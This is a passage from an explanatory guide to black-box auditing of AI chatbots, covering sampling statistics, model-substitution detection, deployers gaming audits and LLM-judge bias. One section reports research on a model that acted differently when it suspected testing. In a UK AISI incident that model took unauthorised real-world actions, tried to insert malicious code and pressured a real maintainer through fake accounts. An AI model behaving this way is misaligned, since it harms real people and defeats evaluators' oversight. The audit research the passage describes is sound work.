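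To plan a test, Qiu uses a classic formula from survey research, in which grouping multiplies the variance by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of questions per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group. If $\rho$ were 0.5 for the fictional chatbot, ten wordings per question would multiply the variance by 5.5, and the 3,000 queries would give about as much precision as 545 independent ones. Qiu found a $\rho$ of about 0.74 for the mathematics templates but only about 0.03 for programming tasks from the same software project, so an auditor should estimate $\rho$ from a pilot.

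The clustered formula doesn't work if the sample contains no failures, because every term in it is zero. It is safe to count groups instead of queries. For 300 questions, each asked in ten wordings, the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 1%, or up to 500 failures a day, instead of 0.1%.

### Small groups and false alarms

An auditor who compares many groups of users will find differences even where none exist. Suppose the fictional chatbot treats everyone alike, and the auditor runs 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), which examines language models used in hiring, combined six models, five measures, four demographic comparisons and eight combinations of settings, for a total of 960 tests. At the same 5% rate, about 48 of them would be false alarms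 if no model treated any group differently.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold for the p-value by the number of tests. The p-value is the probability of measuring a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups get equal treatment. With 20 tests, the auditor reports a difference only if its p-value is below 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but misses more real differences.

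The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. As *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes it, the auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at position $k$, that is no larger than 5% × $k/m$. The auditor then flags that comparison and all those before it. The procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged comparisons, rather than the chance of any false alarm. It is suitable for choosing which differences to retest with fresh queries, but a public accusation of discrimination calls for the stricter standard.

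Small groups can also hide real differences. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) audits a content-moderation system that wrongly flagged 2 of 12 harmless items in an unidentified language and 4 of 46 in English, a gap of 8 percentage points. None of the audit's six comparisons between language groups was statistically significant, even before correction for multiple comparisons. With so few items, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the system wrongly flagged nearly half of the harmless items in the unidentified language. The test was too small to establish either a difference or equal treatment.

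Claims of absence need a similar correction if they cover several kinds of failure. Williams and colleagues checked about 700,000 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. The rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.0004% for any kind that never appeared. They claimed a higher bound, about 0.003% of replies, because they assumed that their review might miss any kind with fewer than ten occurrences, and they divided the 5% risk of error among up to ten possible kinds.

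A confirmed individual failure needs no such correction. If one of 3,000 attacks on the fictional chatbot reveals another tenant's repair complaint, the leak is real even though the other 2,999 attacks failed.

### Failures too rare to sample

Measuring a one-in-100,000 failure rate with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million ordinary queries, as Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026). They reduced this number by exploiting how failures cluster on certain inputs. In one arithmetic template, 82% of the model gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when the problem contained the fraction 2/7. Their method learns which inputs cause trouble, samples those more often, and gives each failure less weight to compensate. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer queries than ordinary sampling for the same precision.

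The fictional auditor could do something similar by asking lockout questions at 20 times their natural frequency and counting each failure as one twentieth of a failure. However, Kim and colleagues worked with templates whose possible names and numbers they could list in full, whereas nobody can list everything a tenant might type. The auditor would also need to know how common each kind of question is.

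Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, get around this problem by defining an artificial population of prompts, which they generate from random numbers using a second language model. They then search in stages for increasingly extreme replies, such as very long ones. If a tenth of the prompts pass the first stage, a tenth of those pass the second, and so on, multiplying the shares gives the probability of the most extreme replies. The method needs only the final replies and as few as 200 queries. They warn, however, that the result doesn't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

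The most ambitious approach is to forecast failures that the test never produced. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe that a prompt a model nearly always refuses may still get a harmful reply once in many attempts. They call the chance of a harmful reply on a single attempt the prompt's elicitation probability, $p$. As people send more prompts, the largest $p$ among them is likely to rise.

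They convert each $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and take the ten prompts with the highest scores. For each, they calculate the fraction of test prompts that score at least as high. If the logarithm of this fraction falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises, they can extend the line to fractions too small to observe. For a deployment with 90,000 prompts, they read off the score that only one prompt in 90,000 should exceed and convert it back into a probability.

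The main experiments covered instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts and used small subsets to predict the highest elicitation probability in much larger ones. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but with an error of that size, the true value behind a forecast of one in 1,000 could be as high as one in 100 or as low as one in 10,000.

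The forecast requires the test prompts to come from the same distribution as the real ones. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the distributions differ, as they do when attackers adapt their prompts to the model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) adds that the straight line has to continue beyond the observed scores, and that the test set has to include the kinds of request with the highest risk. If one of these kinds is too rare to appear among 1,000 test prompts but common enough to appear among a million real ones, the forecast may be far too low.

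Most of the experiments by Jones and colleagues used output probabilities, which count as grey-box access, so a black-box auditor can't rely on them. In a smaller test, the researchers instead estimated each elicitation probability by sampling at least 100 replies to the same prompt. Their forecasts of whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts were correct 75% of the time. With 100 replies to each of 100 prompts, the fictional auditor would use 10,000 queries, half the budget, to forecast a single kind of failure.

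## Checking that the audited system is the one users get

These calculations assume that the auditor's queries reach the same system that users get. This assumption can fail in three ways: the company running the model may have compressed it or swapped it for a cheaper one, the application may change during the audit or soon afterwards, or the deployer may treat the auditor's requests better than everyone else's. In any of these cases, an auditor can measure a failure rate very precisely and still not learn the rate that users experience.

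### Comparing an API with an authentic copy

Companies often quantize models, which means storing the weights with fewer bits. This makes a model cheaper to run but alters some of its replies. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect this and other substitutions from the text of the replies.

The auditor sends 100 ordinary prompts to the API, once each, and collects 100 replies to each prompt from an authentic copy of the model running on their own computer. The auditor then uses the copy to score every reply. For each word in a reply, the copy ranks all the possible next words from most to least likely, and the auditor records the rank of the word that the reply contains. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so replies made of predictable words get low scores.

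Next, the auditor calculates where the API's reply to prompt $i$ falls among the copy's $m$ replies to the same prompt:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\left(\#\{j : s_{ij} < s_i\} + U_i \cdot \#\{j : s_{ij} = s_i\}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of the API's reply, $s_{ij}$ is the score of the copy's $j$-th reply, and $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. A rank of 0.7 means the API's reply scored higher than about 70 of the copy's 100 replies.

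If the API serves the authentic model, its reply is just one more draw from the same pool and is equally likely to land anywhere in the order. Of the 100 ranks, about ten should fall between 0 and 0.1, another ten between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. If the API serves a model that often picks words the authentic one finds unlikely, the ranks bunch up near 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures the bunching by sorting the $n$ ranks and comparing them with evenly spaced values:

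$$\omega^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)} - \frac{k - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Here $r_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest rank. With 100 ranks, the evenly spaced values are 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models differ if identical models would produce an $\omega^2$ at least this large less than 5% of the time.

The test was tried on simulated providers that sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to a substitute, and its detection rate was averaged over all these proportions. The average was between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three small models. For 8-bit versions of two of them, Gemma and Mistral, it was only 0.05, which is what false alarms alone would produce. Hidden system prompts that switched off a model's safety rules were much easier to detect, with averages of at least 0.86.

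On real services, the test flagged the model Llama-3.2-3B in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita. It flagged Gemma at Nebius in 31% of trials and Mistral at Hugging Face in 19%. Authentic models running on a different type of chip triggered it in 6% to 9% of trials. Zhu and colleagues count a service as deviating only if the test flags it in more than 50% of trials, so only the two Llama services failed. This doesn't prove that either company substituted a model on purpose, since an unusual setting could also change the replies.

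The auditor needs the authentic copy of the model to generate 10,000 replies, which would be expensive to buy. The auditor also needs it to get the word probabilities used to compute the scores, because a black-box API doesn't return those probabilities. The test therefore works only for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

### Other kinds of reference

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares only the text of replies. Its test measures whether replies from two sources differ from each other, position by position, more than replies from the same source do. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, it detected compression and watermarking at a median rate of 77%, with a 5% false-alarm rate. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

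Comparing raw text makes the test sensitive to trivial differences. When Zhu and colleagues ran it on the Mistral service, it raised an alarm every time because the API left out a space at the start of each reply. With the space restored, the alarm rate fell to 21%. The reference in Gao and colleagues' test can be an earlier sample from the same API, so an auditor can detect change without having the weights.

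*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audits companies that resell access to other companies' models, using the official API as the reference. The auditors ask the official API about obscure facts the model barely knows, and keep the questions it repeatedly answers the same way, even if the answer is wrong. Consistent mistakes are particularly useful because other models are unlikely to share them. The auditors then count how often the reseller's answers differ from the official ones, allowing for how often the official API's own answers vary.

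For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the official API's answers differed from its own earlier answers on 1.3% of questions. Four resellers' answers differed on 2% to 5% of questions, and those resellers passed. Two others failed, with differences on 13% and 44%. Across all the models in this part of the study, 7 of 28 services failed. In controlled tests, Fang and colleagues detected all 155 substitutions that could plausibly save a reseller money or trouble, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Resellers that substitute only some replies are harder to catch. To detect them 95% of the time, the method needed two rounds of questions, and the reseller had to substitute at least 15% to 55% of replies, depending on the models.

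Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, instead trained classifiers to recognise 24 models by features such as the number of reasoning steps and the correctness of the answer. Their system, GateScope, uses 55 questions on mathematics, science, geography and recent events. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, was 0.968 out of a maximum of 1. At one of ten resellers, only 13% of the replies sold as GPT-5 were classified as GPT-5, compared with 97% from the official API. After 25 turns of conversation, GPT-4o correctly recalled earlier details in all five runs through the official API but in only two of five through another reseller. Lin and colleagues couldn't tell whether that reseller had switched models or silently truncated the conversation.

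A cooperating provider can offer stronger evidence. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) have the provider publish a cryptographic commitment, a code that ties the provider to one model without revealing it. The auditor sends requests like any other user and identifies themselves only after receiving a reply. The provider must then prove how closely the calculations behind that reply match those of the committed model. Producing the proof takes hundreds of times longer than producing the reply, but only audited replies need one. Keeping the records needed for these proofs slows ordinary service by at most 1%.

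| Method | Reference | Sample from the tested service | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Local copy of the weights | 100 replies | 5% false alarms; misses most 8-bit compression |
| Gao and colleagues | Replies from the weights or from an earlier date | About 250 replies | 5% false alarms; 77% median detection |
| Fang and colleagues | Official API | 105 to 681 questions | 0 of 16 false alarms; 155 of 155 detected |
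| Lin and colleagues | Labelled replies from official APIs | 275 replies per model | F1 of 0.968 |
| Guo and colleagues | Committed model and the provider's proofs | 3,000 replies a day | At most 1 in 10 million false alarms a day; at least 30% daily detection if a tenth of replies are dishonest |

Most of these methods suit bare models better than applications. Fang and colleagues added role instructions, retrieved documents and other typical application features to five models. Gao and colleagues' test then raised false alarms in 29 of 30 comparisons of a model with itself, because the additions had changed the replies. Fang and colleagues' own method raised none and still detected all 60 substitutions. But it needs an application that answers obscure factual questions. The fictional city's chatbot would probably refuse to discuss anything except housing, and the method doesn't count unanswered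 questions.

### Comparing an application with itself

The fictional chatbot combines a model with the city's own instructions, documents and filters, and no outsider has an authentic copy of the whole system. The auditor can still compare the chatbot's answers across accounts, networks and dates.

The 500 identity queries sent before the performance phase form the first window, and the five later batches of 100 form the second. Both windows use the same 25 questions about housing law, whose correct answers shouldn't change within a few weeks. In each window, the auditor collects 20 replies to every question, ten through test accounts that the city set up and ten through ordinary accounts on home and mobile connections that the city can't trace to the auditor. The auditor alternates between the two kinds of account so that a midday update affects both equally.

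To compare the accounts, the auditor measures how much the replies to each question differ between the two groups and subtracts how much they differ within each group. The result is the gap between the groups. If the chatbot treats both groups alike, the account labels are interchangeable, so the auditor can shuffle them among the replies to each question, recalculate the gap, and repeat this 1,000 times. Suppose 430 of the shuffles in the first window produce a gap at least as large as the real one. The p-value is then about 43%, so there is no sign of special treatment. The auditor next shuffles the dates instead of the accounts to compare the two windows, and only 3 of 1,000 shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one. The p-value is about 0.4%, which is strong evidence that the chatbot changed.

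The first result is much weaker evidence than the second. The comparison between accounts uses 250 replies from each group, about as many as Gao and colleagues used, and their test missed nearly a quarter of typical alterations to bare models. Their test was also less sensitive when it compared characters instead of tokens, and an outside auditor of a chatbot can see only characters.

Comparing failure rates instead of texts would miss even more changes. If the chatbot's failure rate rose from 4% to 6%, it would exceed the city's 5% limit, but a comparison of 500 independent graded replies from each window would find a significant difference only about 30% of the time. But a difference in the text may not matter to tenants. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between how much two services' replies differed and how much their accuracy differed on programming tasks.

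The batches help date a change. The auditor compares each batch with the first window, using a Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 1%. If the batch before the explainability phase is the first to differ, the change probably happened during the fairness phase. The auditor should then ask the city what it changed, repeat a sample of the performance questions, and report the earlier results as applying to the old version. The auditor can miss a change when batches are small, so both halves of each fairness comparison should also be sent close together. Otherwise, an update between Emily's request and Fatima's could look like discrimination.

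After the audit, the city could have the auditor repeat the 25 questions every month, ten times each, and rerun the performance phase if the replies differ. This could catch unannounced model updates, which would not trigger the retests that IMDA recommends after known changes. But asking single questions in fresh sessions would miss some faults, such as the Claude Code bug that appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour.

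### What a dishonest deployer can hide

The comparison between accounts relies on the deployer not recognising the ordinary accounts as the auditor's. If it recognises all of the auditor's requests, it can hide almost anything. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves this for audits through a single interface that the deployer controls. The deployer knows the auditor's questions and what the auditor will calculate from the answers, so if its real system would fail, it can return a compliant system's answers instead. The auditor then receives exactly what an honest, compliant company might have sent, so more queries don't help.

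A deployer can often pass an audit by changing only a few answers. Suppose the fictional chatbot offers an appointment to 40% of 500 tenants in one group and 30% of 500 in another, and the city allows a gap of 5 percentage points. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by 0.2 points, so changing 25 of the 1,000 answers is enough to pass.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes a defence that mixes in check questions whose true answers the auditor already has from another source, such as the public version of the system. If the deployer changes $m$ of $n$ answers without knowing which questions are checks, the probability of catching it is

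$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^k$$

where $k$ is the number of check questions and $q$ is the probability that each one is actually present in the audit. With 25 changed answers in 1,000 and $q = 1$, the auditor needs 119 check questions for a 95% chance of catching the deployer. This calculation assumes that the true answers are fixed. A chatbot may give different answers to the same question by chance, so the fictional auditor would need to repeat each check before treating a mismatch as manipulation.

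*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that a deployer can manipulate an audit more easily if it sees all the questions before answering any of them. Sending the questions one at a time makes it harder for the deployer to plan which answers to change, and lets the auditor follow up on suspicious answers. The paper also recommends deciding beforehand which sets of answers would be plausible for the task, so that an implausible set stands out.

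Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, consider manipulation after the audit, in which the deployer replaces its model with one that still gives all the answers on record. They call an audit manipulation-proof if its fairness estimate stays accurate to within a margin $\epsilon$ for every model that fits those answers. For randomly chosen questions, Godinot and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, give the number of queries needed as

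$$O\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\log|\mathcal{H}|\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of models that the deployer could be using. As with a confidence interval, halving the margin takes four times as many queries, and a wider choice of models also takes more. This guarantee is realistic for simple decision rules, but a language model could repeat 20,000 recorded answers and behave completely differently on every other question. A chatbot's auditor has to rely on retesting with new questions instead.

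Auditors can be dishonest too. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) examines audits in which several auditors pool their results and one of them secretly works for the company. The dishonest auditor can enter false answers into the calculation, so proving that the auditors did the arithmetic correctly doesn't solve the problem.

### Models that behave differently in tests

Even if the deployer is honest, the model may behave differently when a request looks like a test. Much of the evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it took unauthorised actions affecting real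 people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model tried to insert malicious code into a software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The model often described the maintainer, a real person, as part of the simulation.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with simulated tools and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was real. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. An auditor therefore can't rely on a chatbot's answers to predict what it will do.

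Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier Anthropic models, but they think this may be partly because its reasoning more often mentioned a possible test of its behaviour. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the recreated incident because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results.

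A black-box auditor can't read the model's reasoning, and even that reasoning may not mention a suspicion of being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and found that in about 29% of transcripts the model suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down.

These experiments involved long tasks with tools, and a chatbot answering a question about deposits has fewer clues that it is in a test. The fictional auditor can still reduce the risk by copying the way tenants write, including spelling mistakes and missing details. The auditor can use some of the robustness queries to send the same questions with and without an obvious label, such as "Test case 14". If the labelled questions get better answers, the chatbot's good results elsewhere in the audit may also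 depend on the requests looking like tests.

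## Measuring performance by grading a sample of answers

Suppose the identity checks find no sign that the chatbot has changed or gives the fictional auditor special treatment. The auditor can then use 3,000 queries to test whether the chatbot meets the city's 5% limit for faulty replies to tenants' ordinary questions. The test requires realistic questions and a reliable way to grade the replies.

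### Finding questions without the chat logs

The city's chat logs would be the best source of questions, but they contain tenants' personal details and the city may refuse to share them. The auditor can instead draw questions from public documents, experts and research on users, each of which biases the sample differently.

A language model can turn a page about deposits into dozens of questions the page answers. The Open Data Institute (ODI) generated more than 22,000 question-and-answer pairs this way from the UK government's website to compare 11 models. Each question comes with a reference answer, which makes grading easier. But generated questions tend to share the documents' vocabulary and to cover only problems the documents solve. A tenant may write "landlord kept my money" where the document has "return of a security deposit", so a test made only from documents will probably overstate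 the chatbot's performance.

Experts know which mistakes are serious. In MJRC's *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, a study of 15 countries, subject experts scored chatbots' answers for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone. However, a housing lawyer asked to write questions will probably choose difficult cases and phrase them precisely, so the chatbot may fail more often than it does with ordinary tenants.

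User research includes search queries, calls to advice lines, posts on tenants' forums and interviews. It gives the most natural wording, but the mix of problems may differ from what users bring to the chatbot. Tenants who don't know they have a legal problem won't appear in any of these sources.

The fictional auditor can combine all three by taking the wording and proportions from user research, the reference answers from the documents, and corrections from the lawyer. The set should also include some questions that the documents don't answer, because the right reply to those is to say so and refer the tenant to an adviser.

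### Who grades the replies

Simple rules can grade some replies. If the deadline for contesting an eviction is 14 days, a program can search each reply for "14 days". The search is cheap to run and repeatable, but it would reject "two weeks" and accept "you no longer have 14 days". Rules work best for numbers, links and fixed phrases.

A housing lawyer can recognize a correct answer even when it is paraphrased, and can judge whether an omission matters. But at five minutes per reply, grading 3,000 replies takes 250 hours. Lawyers can disagree, so two of them should independently grade some of the same replies and settle their differences before grading the rest.

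An LLM judge is a language model that receives the question, the reference answer, the reply and grading instructions, and returns a grade. Judges have known biases. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi et al., 2026) lists a preference for longer replies, for replies from the judge's own model family, and for whichever of two replies comes first. It cites an estimate of 5 to 15 percentage points for this last bias, which an auditor can avoid by having the judge grade each reply separately. The preference for the judge's own model family is harder to avoid because a black-box auditor may not know which model the application uses. The paper recommends using several judges, which helps unless they all make the same mistakes.

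The auditor has to compare the automated judge's grades with a person's grades on the same replies. The percentage of matching grades is a poor measure of the judge's quality. If 4% of replies are faulty, a judge that passes everything agrees with the person 96% of the time and never finds a fault. The auditor needs both sensitivity, the share of faulty replies that the judge flags, and specificity, the share of good replies that it passes.

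### Correcting for an imperfect judge

The replies that a judge flags are a mixture of real faults and false alarms. If $\theta$ is the true failure rate, the flagged share is

$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

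Suppose the fictional auditor has a judge grade the replies to 600 eviction questions, and the judge flags 90 replies (15%) as faulty. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected failure rate is (0.15 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.80, or 12.5%. About 26 of the 90 flags are false alarms, and the judge missed about 11 faulty replies.

The correction matters even more for an application that rarely fails. At a true failure rate of 4%, this judge would flag 8.2% of replies, and more than half of its flags would be false alarms. An auditor who used the raw figure would wrongly conclude that the chatbot exceeds the city's 5% limit. At true failure rates above 25%, the same judge would flag fewer replies than actually fail.

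Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include the uncertainty about the judge itself. If the lawyer could grade 600 independent replies and found an error rate of about 12%, the 95% interval would be plus or minus 2.6 percentage points. With a judge, the standard error is roughly

$$SE = \frac{1}{q_1+q_0-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

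where $q_1$ is the sensitivity, $q_0$ is the specificity, $n$ is the number of replies that only the judge grades, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of faulty and good replies in a separate set that the lawyer grades too. Suppose the lawyer grades another 200 eviction replies and finds 25 faulty. The interval around 12.5% is then plus or minus 5.5 points, twice as wide as if the lawyer had graded all 600.

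The lawyer's 200 grades alone would give an interval of plus or minus 4.6 points, so in this example the auditor would do better to ignore the judge. Even an unlimited number of judged replies would only narrow the interval to plus or minus 4.2 points. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with seven real judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two anonymous replies. None of the judges was accurate enough to beat human grading alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

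A related method called PPI++ uses the same 200 grades more efficiently. It starts from the lawyer's failure rate and adjusts it for how the judge's flags differ between the two sets:

$$\hat\theta = \text{lawyer's rate} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on the 600} - \text{judge's rate on the 200})$$

Suppose the lawyer finds 14% of the 200 replies faulty, while the judge flags 17% of them and 15% of the 600. The 200 were probably slightly worse than usual, so the estimate should fall. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely the judge's grades follow the lawyer's. For this judge it is about 0.5, so the estimate falls by half of the two-point difference, to 13%. The interval is now about plus or minus 3.5 points. This method requires the 200 replies to be a random sample from the same population as the 600. Rogan and Gladen's formula doesn't, as long as the judge's error rates are the same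 in both sets.

Those error rates can differ between applications. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Raw grades from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. PPI++ with separate human grades for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

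The fictional auditor therefore shouldn't reuse a judge's error rates from an audit of another chatbot, or even of last year's version of the same chatbot. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to find similar comments by different reviewers of scientific papers. The judge had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on a sample that contained no pairs of human reviewers, so the paper had to assume that these rates carry over to such pairs.

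No formula can identify which individual replies are faulty, so for a hard gate the lawyer has to read every reply that the judge flags as dangerous. If that review finds no dangerous replies in a sample of 3,000, but the judge catches only 85% of dangerous replies, the rule of three's upper bound on the rate of dangerous replies rises from 0.1% to about 0.12%.

### The EBU and BBC study of news answers

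In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, one of the largest audits to rely on human graders. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

The organisers started with common search queries from real audiences and chose 30 that most of the broadcasters had covered, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They didn't select for difficulty or try to trick the assistants. Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, each broadcaster put the questions to all four assistants, using a new chat every time. The broadcaster asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's news where possible, and lifted any technical blocks that normally prevented them from accessing its articles.

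A total of 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster, and context. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it. Project teams then checked every significant issue for evidence, which would have removed false alarms but not caught faults that the journalists missed.

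The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers and at least a minor one in 81%. Significant issues were most common in sourcing (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%).

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy, excluding quotations | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
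| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result but the fewest answers with significant factual errors. It did badly because of its sourcing, with 42% of its answers having no direct links and many crediting a broadcaster without linking to the relevant article. The study notes that the request to use a particular broadcaster's news may have caused these problems, in which case ordinary users would see them less often. The press release, EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), gives the rate of misrepresentation as 45%. This overstates the finding, because a correct answer without a link could count towards that figure.

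Some of the factual errors were serious. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. Perplexity told the Czech broadcaster that surrogacy was illegal in Czechia, where the law neither prohibits nor explicitly allows it. The assistants refused to answer only 0.5% of all questions, including extra ones that some broadcasters added.

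Results varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The 2,709 answers are therefore much weaker evidence about news questions in general than the same number of independent answers would be. If the correlation between answers to the same question were only 0.1, they would be about as informative as 270 independent answers. The organisers also had to choose the questions well in advance, so few covered developing stories, which assistants handle badly.

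The BBC had run a smaller study in December 2024. Its share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% of 362 in that first round to 37% of 237 in the second. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval for this 14-point fall would run from 6 to 22 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The fall in inaccurate answers, from 31% to 25%, could be due to chance. The BBC used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, which could hide some of the improvement. The second round also had fewer developing stories, which could exaggerate the improvement.

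### How assistants do now

The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 results (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). More recent studies use different questions and standards, so their results can't be added to the BBC's comparison.

The largest of these studies, *Introducing NewsBench* from the testing company Forum AI, covers 12,542 answers to 3,136 prompts about news, politics and consumer topics. About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error, with rates of 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. These figures aren't comparable with EBU's 20%, because EBU counted only errors that could materially mislead a reader. One of the tested models, GPT-5.5, is no longer OpenAI's latest.

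Forum AI used LLM judges that agreed with its experts 86% of the time. If the judges' sensitivity and specificity were both 0.86, correcting for their mistakes would lower the overall error rate from 30% to 22% but give ChatGPT an impossible error rate below zero. The mistakes must therefore be distributed differently, and readers need both the sensitivity and the specificity to correct the results.

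In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact used far fewer questions but graded the answers by hand. Its staff asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated figures as current, or rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A housing chatbot could just as easily make the second mistake.

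Tests using false claims also give mixed results. In *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on foreign propaganda, and the chatbots challenged the false claims more often. In the same month, Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated misinformation about fake content both before and after Full Fact published fact checks. Assistants now answer many news questions well, but their error rates vary too much by product and question for a single number to describe them all.

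### Singapore Airlines' search assistant

Testing a company's own application requires a test set based on the company's documents. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes such a test of the assistant on Singapore Airlines' public website, which uses the airline's internal databases to answer travel questions. Resaro, a testing firm, carried out the test with the airline and IMDA and also wrote the account, so readers have only the tester's description of its own work.

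The airline supplied the questions from its internal tests, with the correct answers and source documents. Resaro used a language model to generate more questions and altered the airline's questions with misspellings and synonyms. About two thirds of the final 2,800 questions were fully synthetic, and the rest were altered versions of the airline's. The airline had already improved the assistant after its internal tests, so the altered questions may have been easier for the assistant than new questions from passengers.

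For each question, one language model split the assistant's answer and the reference answer into separate claims. A judge then compared the two lists of claims to measure the answer's precision and its recall, which is another word for completeness. Resaro combined the two in an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

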